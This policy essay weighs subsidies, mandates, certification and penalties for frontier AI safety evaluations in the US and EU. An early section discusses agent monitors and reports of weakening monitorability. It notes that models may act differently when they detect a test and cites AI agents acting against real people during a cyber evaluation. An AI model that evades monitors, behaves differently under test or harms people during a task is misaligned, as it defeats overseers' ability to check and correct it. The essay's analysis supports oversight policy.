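Evaluations are best at showing that a model has a dangerous ability or a faulty safeguard. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have had enough time or given it the right tools. A subsidy for passing such a test would reward the failure to break in, which is the less informative result.

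Repeated failure to defeat a safeguard provides some evidence that it works. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* at the 95 percent confidence level. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be one in 1,000, so as many as 1,000 of a million similar attempts might succeed. This calculation assumes that later attempts resemble the tester's, but real attackers look for methods the tester did not try. Models may also behave differently when they can detect a test.

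Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that computing costs were soaring and that dangerous abilities were becoming harder to measure. Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release. A condition that requires an evaluator to test a model should therefore specify the minimum time and access the evaluator must have. Otherwise, a developer could qualify by giving the evaluator only two days.

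Evaluations can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, reported in August that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, after the institute had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. If a subsidy had depended on one of the paused tests, the developer would have had to wait or lose the money through no fault of its own.

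AI agents need checking after release as well as before it, because they may work alone for hours. Developers use monitors for this, typically other AI models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight was likely to change. AISI then tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. It also stated that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

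This finding is a problem for any certificate that depends on monitoring. A monitor that catches 95 percent of bad actions by this year's model may catch fewer by the next model, even if the developer changes nothing else. A subsidy should therefore pay for a monitor that an evaluator has tested with the model in use, and the certificate should expire when the developer replaces either the monitor or the model.

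An evaluator also needs an agreed standard to certify against. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as some risks now appear during development. A certificate that covered only released models would miss a dangerous model that a developer was using internally. The institute plans to help establish best practice that could later lead to formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements itself.

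Given these limits, a reasonable condition for a subsidy would cover how well the model is tested and how the developer responds. An evaluator that the developer did not choose would run agreed types of test on the release version, with enough time and access. The developer would publish the results and explain what it had done about each serious finding. Officials could enforce this condition, and meeting it would take far more work than publishing a framework, but it would not establish that the model was safe.

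### Who could certify

A tax authority can check spending, and it already has the power to inspect accounts, recover credits and prosecute fraud. To confirm anything about a model, it would need a certificate from another body, as it does for the orphan drug credit.

In the United States, the most obvious source of that certificate is CAISI, the federal evaluation agency. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't depend on developers for contracts. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster to set up and more independent than a new industry of private auditors.

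CAISI cannot do this now. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and half the cost of the one evaluation programme in the earlier example. The agency, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader. The government fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The agency has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

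Two former officials say that, under a recent White House arrangement, the agency's staff report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the connection could bring the agency more attention and money. The risk of interference would be greater if a certificate were worth $50 million to a developer. After the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably wonder whether its politics would affect how officials judged its model. Publishing the test methods and allowing appeals to an independent panel would help.

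Private certifiers are the other possibility. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess them twice a year. CAISI's director would license IVOs after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. Developers would have to give the IVOs access to staff, systems and uncensored records.

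The draft creates a legal duty and offers developers no money, but a subsidy could use the same certifiers. The draft's fines would also supply part of the penalty that a subsidy needs. A developer that misled the government in its report after an audit, or refused the verifier access, could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A 50-day violation could therefore cost $50 million, the same as the penalty in the earlier example.

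Developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system. The draft includes conflict-of-interest rules to protect verifiers' independence, and it requires the director to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. Verifiers would also have to report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. On a literal reading, the revocation and reporting rules conflict, because a verifier that admitted a mistake would give the director grounds to revoke its licence. Revocation would work better as a punishment for concealing mistakes or using poor methods.

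The draft protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But under the draft, a careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence.

The standard for verification would be very demanding. A model would have "acceptable" protection if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. This is close to certifying that the system is safe. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer could look for the more optimistic one. A subsidy could avoid this problem by paying for a completed assessment and a published response, whatever the verifier concluded.

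Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, and only the largest developers would need to use one. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September.

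Whichever body Congress chose would have to develop much of what it needed. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that most of what would make OpenAI's proposed system work "has yet to be built". There is no real pool of qualified auditors and no agreed way to measure whether people could lose control of a model. Key terms also need definitions, which can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws before their federal replacement was ready.

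A safety subsidy starting next year would face the same shortage. It could begin with conditions that existing organisations can check, such as a completed outside test, while public grants helped more evaluators train staff and develop methods. OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI make such grants, which Khan considers probably necessary. However, the agency's choice of recipients would influence which testing methods spread.

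### When to pay

A government that pays before the work is done has to recover the money from companies that cheat, and it may not get all of it back if a company has spent the money, gone bankrupt or moved its assets. Suppose the government recovers half of what it paid, on average, and charges no penalty. With the same $50 million subsidy and $20 million compliance cost, the timing of payment changes how often officials must catch a breach.

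| Timing of the $50 million payment | What a cheat loses if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | $25 million | 80% |
| Half in advance, half after verification | $37.5 million | 53% |
| All after verification | $50 million | 40% |

If recipients are paid only after verification, officials also have to check every one of them, so *q* depends only on how good the checks are. And the government doesn't have to sue to keep money it hasn't yet paid.

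But waiting for payment is expensive for honest recipients. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $50 million paid after two years is worth about $41 million today. For small organisations that can't afford to wait, paying modest amounts in advance is better, even though some of the money will be lost.

Paying larger recipients in stages is a sensible compromise if each payment depends on something officials can confirm. A developer might receive $10 million when the assigned evaluator gets full access to the model, $25 million when the developer publishes the evaluator's report and its own response, and $15 million one year after release if it has reported any new problems promptly. If most of the money came at the first stage, the developer would have little reason to complete the later stages.

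The government must also decide what happens when the verifier is late. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Khan points out that this would make the requirement weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Paying a subsidy automatically after a missed deadline would have the same fault, since developers would collect money for tests that nobody had completed. An extension would be fairer if the government paid for the delay. Two extra weeks would cost the developer in the earlier example $20 million, so having to cover that cost would give officials a good reason to hire enough testers.

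### If a certified model proves unsafe

A certified model can turn out to be unsafe even though its developer met every requirement. An attacker may discover a method that no evaluator knew about, or the developer may add a feature that makes an old weakness more serious. In other cases, the developer may have hidden a bad result. These cases call for different responses, and a contract that demanded repayment in all of them would discourage careful developers from applying.

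Under the carbon-capture rules, which deal with a similar problem, a company may have to repay credits it claimed in the previous three years if stored gas leaks, even if it followed its plan. This is reasonable for a credit that pays for each tonne stored, because the public has not received what it paid for. A subsidy for completing and publishing an evaluation is different, because the public has received the evaluation even if the model later fails.

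Developers also need a reason to report problems they discover themselves. Suppose a developer has received $50 million and would have to repay it all if it admitted that its model was unsafe. If it hid the problem and was caught, it would have to repay the money and pay a $50 million penalty. Staying silent is the better choice unless the chance of detection is at least 50 percent. If reporting the problem meant losing only a final payment of $10 million, while hiding it still put $100 million at risk, a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough.

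The contract should therefore let a developer keep what it has earned if it reports a problem quickly and corrects it, but require it to repay the whole subsidy with interest if it conceals one. The seven-day limit in the House draft would be a useful model for the reporting deadline. Further payments should stop until an evaluator has tested the correction. Officials would also have to warn other agencies and customers that rely on the certificate, because a procurement preference could otherwise keep an unsafe model in use.

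Neither repayment nor a penalty of this size would do much about a catastrophe. The draft Act counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, 20 times the subsidy in the example, and any money the government recovered would go to the treasury, not the victims. Withdrawing a subsidy also doesn't take a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Even then, the Secretary could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

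## Choosing between subsidies and mandates, or combining them

A developer can escape any of the conditions described so far by turning down the money. A mandate applies to that developer too, if a legislature passes it and somebody enforces it. At the end of 2026, the US government relies mostly on voluntary promises about frontier AI, while the European Union and a few American states have passed mandates. None of these governments pays developers to comply. American clean-energy law suggests how a government could make a payment almost compulsory to accept, and how quickly a later government could cancel it.

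### Developers that decline

Suppose five developers are about to release models. Four models each impose $100 million of expected harm on other people. The fifth imposes $400 million, because its developer has cut corners to catch up. An evaluation programme would halve the harm from any of them. If the four accept a subsidy and the fifth declines, total expected harm falls from $800 million to $600 million. If all five obey a mandate, it falls to $400 million. The subsidy therefore removes half as much harm as the mandate, even though four of the five developers accept it.

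The fifth developer may also gain the most by declining, because it can catch up while the others are testing. Economists call this a holdout problem.

Some AI developers stay out of voluntary safety schemes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign, nor did any foreign developer. Their absence is weak evidence of carelessness, but the accord does nothing to change their behaviour.

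Mandates have gaps as well. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, would require only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending to hire an independent verifier, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers in the next tier down, which starts at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending, would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A research company that trained a powerful model but sold nothing would fall outside both tiers, however much it spent.

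In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to thresholds for individual models because many compute thresholds would have missed new reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. He would instead apply the rules to companies and cover everything they develop.

A mandate also needs penalties that cost more than compliance. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that would lose $55 million by complying with a duty would lose less by paying one fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, and even a 4 percent chance of paying it has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the $55 million.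 California's fines may be large enough for the duties its law imposes, which are mostly to publish and report.

### The rules at the end of 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

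The only funding in the order is for tools that find software vulnerabilities, and officials were to look for the money in existing grant programmes. The order does not tie those grants to the review. If the review delayed a release by a full 30 days, it would cost the developer in the earlier example about $43 million, and the government would pay none of it. A developer that could run the review alongside its own final tests would lose much less.

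Companies may take part for other reasons, such as goodwill or the hope of avoiding a stricter law. Newsday (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. It also quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears the government could use its discretion over the review against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the review's rules, arguing that secrecy disadvantages smaller labs. Adding a payment would make secrecy harder to defend, since outsiders couldn't check whether the companies paid had earned it.

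Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes that it creates extensive administrative machinery. A later government could make the same review a condition for receiving a subsidy or a legal requirement.

The September accord calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text allows the measures to become law later but creates no penalties. Gan's model suggests that audits alone would leave developers free to race.

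On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold the board reviews by then. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

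A subsidy for hiring an auditor would now pay these six companies for something they have already promised to do. Paying them to publish the auditor's full report would achieve more, because under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Maximum penalty | Payment for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities | None | None |
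| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce their risks, protect them and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
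| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Frameworks, reports, audits and, for the largest developers, independent verification | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | None in the sponsor's summary |

California's law also calls for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but does not offer computing time as a reward for meeting the law's safety requirements.

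The mandates that pass tend to be modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. Such a mandate mainly affects developers that lag behind that practice. In the earlier example, where four of five developers already publish evaluations, a mandate would cost taxpayers only the expense of enforcing it, while a subsidy would cost them up to $75 million.

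Legal duties can also be unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like a recent one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

### Getting a law through Congress

Voluntary agreements are by far the fastest of these instruments to adopt. The accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire auditors. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

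Strong mandates have often passed only after a disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers obtain a regulator's approval before training and releasing the largest models. It cites a 1937 American medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it gave the regulator only 60 days to object. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

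No AI disaster on that scale has forced Congress to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that members of both parties are forming an AI safety caucus in the House. It cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Outgoing Republican congressman Thomas Massie doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", since technology companies fund campaigns. His objection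 applies at least as strongly to subsidies, which would give the same companies public money.

The main dispute over the federal bills is about state laws. The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked states for three years from regulating AI model development. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall.

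Relief from state laws is a kind of reward to the industry for accepting federal duties. It costs the treasury nothing, but unlike a conditional subsidy, it benefits every developer, including those that break the federal rules.

Tax credits have a procedural advantage in Congress. The Senate can change taxes and spending by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most regulation needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. The clean-energy credits of 2022 passed through reconciliation, as did the law that cut them three years later.

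### A voluntary condition that few could refuse

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set two rates for many clean-energy credits. The owner of a large solar farm could claim 6 percent of its cost, or 30 percent if the builders paid the locally prevailing wage and employed enough apprentices. Suppose a farm cost $100 million to build without meeting these conditions and $105 million if it met them. After the credit, the owner would pay $94 million without meeting the conditions and $73.5 million if the farm met them.

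The Act did not require owners to pay these wages, but those that refused would have struggled to compete. Congress got this result partly by keeping the basic rate low. Just before the Act, a solar farm could claim 26 percent with no wage condition, so Congress in effect made most of an existing subsidy conditional.

Congress could attach a safety condition to four fifths of the research credit, the same share that is conditional in the solar credit. The developer in the earlier example received $9.8 million under section 41, so it would lose about $7.8 million by refusing. The government would need no new money. That loss would be enough to persuade the developer to publish an evaluator's report, but not to undertake a $55 million evaluation programme. Congress would have to limit the condition to companies that train frontier models, since most companies that claim the research credit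 have nothing to do with AI.

The Act also dealt sensibly with mistakes. A company that had underpaid its workers could keep the full credit by paying them the difference with interest and paying the government a penalty of $5,000 per worker. If the violation was deliberate, it owed the workers three times the difference and the government $10,000 per worker. Projects smaller than one megawatt got the higher rate without meeting the conditions.

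An AI subsidy could include the same exemption for small projects and the same heavier penalties for deliberate violations. The remedy for mistakes is harder to adopt, because a builder can pay missing wages a year late, but a developer can't make up a missed pre-release evaluation after the model is released.

### Repeal

A safety condition attached to a subsidy would disappear if Congress cancelled the subsidy to save money. Congress had intended the tax credits for new wind and solar farms to last until at least 2032, but the tax law of July 2025 limited them to farms that begin construction within a year or enter service by the end of 2027. Farms that miss both deadlines lose the credit and the wage condition attached to it, even though the wage rules were not the reason for the cuts.

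AI mandates have been at least as fragile when a president imposed them alone. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Certified Safe* noted the following year that no existing model had reached the threshold. Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said of the June 2026 order that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

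The mandate lasted less than 15 months and the wind and solar credits less than three years. But the mandate came from an executive order and the credits from an act of Congress, and the mandates in the EU AI Act and California's law remain in force.

The risk of repeal makes a subsidy less valuable from the start. A payment of $15 million a year for ten years is worth about $92 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If there is a 15 percent chance each year that Congress will cancel the subsidy, it is worth about $47 million. The government would have to promise nearly twice as much to have the same effect on a developer deciding whether to build a permanent testing team. Developers may also delay spending on compliance with a mandate if they expect a new government to repeal it.

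Companies that receive a subsidy have a reason to defend it, while companies under a mandate often have a reason to oppose it. That should make subsidies more durable, and the 2025 law did spare some recipients, including nuclear power stations and carbon-capture projects. If a safety subsidy does end, though, a developer that was running evaluations only for the money can stop immediately, whereas a wind farm keeps producing power after its subsidy ends.

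### Competition with other countries

The fear of losing ground to China affects even voluntary schemes. Trump postponed signing an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to interfere with America's lead. A subsidy avoids this objection only if it pays for research and not for a slower release.

The risk that a mandate will drive developers abroad depends on how legislators write it. The EU AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, so a developer that moved its offices or computers elsewhere would still be covered unless it gave up its European customers. A tax credit for research done in the United States has a narrower reach, because research done at a laboratory in Paris or Beijing does not qualify.

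Subsidies and mandates have little effect on a foreign developer that neither sells in the country nor wants its money. According to Newsweek, Amodei would support a verifiable pause in advanced AI development if it included China, but he thinks this is unlikely. He proposes strong regulation in democracies, along with limits on chip exports and tighter security at AI labs to slow China down. On that view, export controls would offset the delay caused by safety rules.

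### Paying for more than the law requires

The simplest combination is a legal minimum with payments for going beyond it. A law could require every frontier developer to have an outside evaluation before release, while a subsidy paid for the further steps suggested earlier, such as having a second evaluator repeat the tests. Careless developers could then no longer skip testing, and the government would spend nothing on the basic evaluation that most developers already carry out.

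The payments could also help legislators decide when to raise the minimum. If four developers accepted money to repeat their tests and the repeats found serious problems, there would be a strong case for making repeat testing compulsory. But developers might foresee this and refuse the money to avoid showing that the stricter rule was practical. A developer that had already paid to set up repeat testing would instead have reason to support a mandate, since it would impose the same cost on its rivals.

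### Fees that pay for rebates

A government could also use a feebate, which charges developers that fail a requirement and gives the money to those that meet it. In the earlier example, the net costs of an evaluation programme for the three developers are $5 million, $15 million and $55 million. Suppose each must either complete the programme or pay a $20 million fee, and those that complete it share the fees.

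The first two complete the programme, and the third pays $20 million instead. That money is split equally between the first two, leaving the first $5 million better off and the second $5 million worse off. Taxpayers pay only for administration, whereas a uniform subsidy large enough to attract all three would have cost them $165 million.

The fee would have to exceed $55 million to persuade the third developer. At that point all three would complete the programme, nobody would pay the fee and there would be no rebates. Developers that complete the programme therefore receive money only while another developer is paying the fee. This protects the public budget, but it makes the reward unpredictable for a developer deciding whether to invest.

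France introduced a feebate for new cars in 2008, with rebates for low emissions and fees for high ones. So many buyers chose cars with rebates that the scheme lost money. The economists Xavier D'Haultfœuille, Pauline Givord and Xavier Boutin estimated that it also increased emissions, partly because the rebates led people to buy more cars. An AI feebate could likewise encourage more development if officials set the rebates too high or the standard too low. A feebate also needs the same legal power over reluctant developers as a mandate, so it can't replace one when a legislature refuses to regulate.

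### Safety terms in state tax breaks

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. For a $10 billion data centre with $7 billion of equipment, exemption from a 6 percent tax would save the owner $420 million. States have attached conditions to such exemptions before. Virginia's exemption has required minimum levels of investment and job creation, and Illinois's required data centres to be carbon neutral or earn a green building certificate.

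A state could make the exemption conditional on any frontier developer using the building completing an outside evaluation. Owners replace AI chips every few years and would need the exemption each time, so the state would keep some influence after the building opened. The owner would still need a contract requiring its tenant to cooperate, as with the federal data-centre credit discussed earlier.

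The main weakness of conditions set by individual states is that states compete for data centres. If Virginia imposed a costly condition and Ohio did not, a data centre owner could build the next one in Ohio. A group of states with the same condition would have more influence than one acting alone.

The FRONTIER Act could also prevent states from doing this, because it would stop them imposing new obligations on developers concerning audits, incident reports or disclosure of catastrophic risks. According to the sponsor's summary, which doesn't mention tax breaks, the Act preserves state procurement rules. A state could argue that a condition for an optional tax break is not an obligation. Developers might reply that it is one in practice, because nobody can afford to refuse $420 million.

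### Rewards other than money

Ball proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Several private certifiers would compete on factors such as cost and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care and would remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection laws.

Legal protection would attract different developers than a cash payment would. Suppose certification costs two developers $20 million each. Without legal protection, one expects to pay $10 million in damages for misuse and the other $80 million. Only the second has a reason to join, so legal protection may reach a risky developer that would turn down a modest subsidy. But it also removes the $80 million in expected damages that gave that developer a reason to be careful. To avoid increasing harm, certification would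 have to prevent at least as much harm as the threat of lawsuits did.

OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability in its proposal for a federal law, even though it would presumably benefit from them. Ball's protection is narrower, since it covers only misuse by customers and a developer has to earn it. It is also worth little for the largest catastrophes, because bankruptcy already limits how much a company would pay.

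Permission to cooperate would be a cheaper reward. Ball notes that developers risk breaking competition law if they share safety information directly, and suggests that a private certifier or the government could act as an intermediary. OpenAI asks for legal certainty on the same point. Limiting such a channel to certified developers would give developers another reason to get certified. But withholding news of a new attack from uncertified developers could put the public at risk, so urgent warnings should go to all developers.

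### When a mandate makes a subsidy redundant

Suppose that breaking a mandate brings a fine *F* with probability *q*, and that a developer receives a subsidy *S* only after officials verify that it has complied. If compliance costs *c*, the developer complies when

*c* ≤ *S* + *qF*.

If the expected fine, *qF*, already exceeds the cost of compliance, *c*, a subsidy does not increase compliance. If compliance costs $55 million and a developer that does not comply has a 50% chance of paying a $60 million fine, the expected fine is $30 million and a $25 million subsidy would cover the difference. Raising the fine to $110 million would make the subsidy unnecessary.

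Public money can still be useful alongside a well-enforced mandate. A grant might keep a small developer in business when the law's fixed costs would otherwise close it, or pay companies to comply before the deadline. It could also help relieve the shortage of evaluators described earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must supply independent checks itself until a private market for them develops.

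### Legal limits

The US government can set conditions for the activities it funds, but it has less freedom to control what recipients say elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups it funded to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A condition that a developer publish the results of a subsidised evaluation should therefore be legally safer than one that it endorse an official view of AI risk. The Court also limits Congress's power to impose conditions on states. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not coerce them by threatening to withdraw all their existing funding for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

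EU countries generally need the European Commission's approval, or an exemption, before giving selected companies aid that could distort competition and trade within the EU. If a country pays the aid without either and the Commission finds it incompatible with EU rules, the country must recover the money with interest. The rules on environmental aid have also generally restricted payments for meeting EU standards already in force. A similar approach to AI would rule out most subsidies for obeying the AI Act but could still allow payments for doing more than it requires.

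World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A safety condition that developers from any country could meet would not breach that ban, but a data-centre credit that also required American-made chips probably would.
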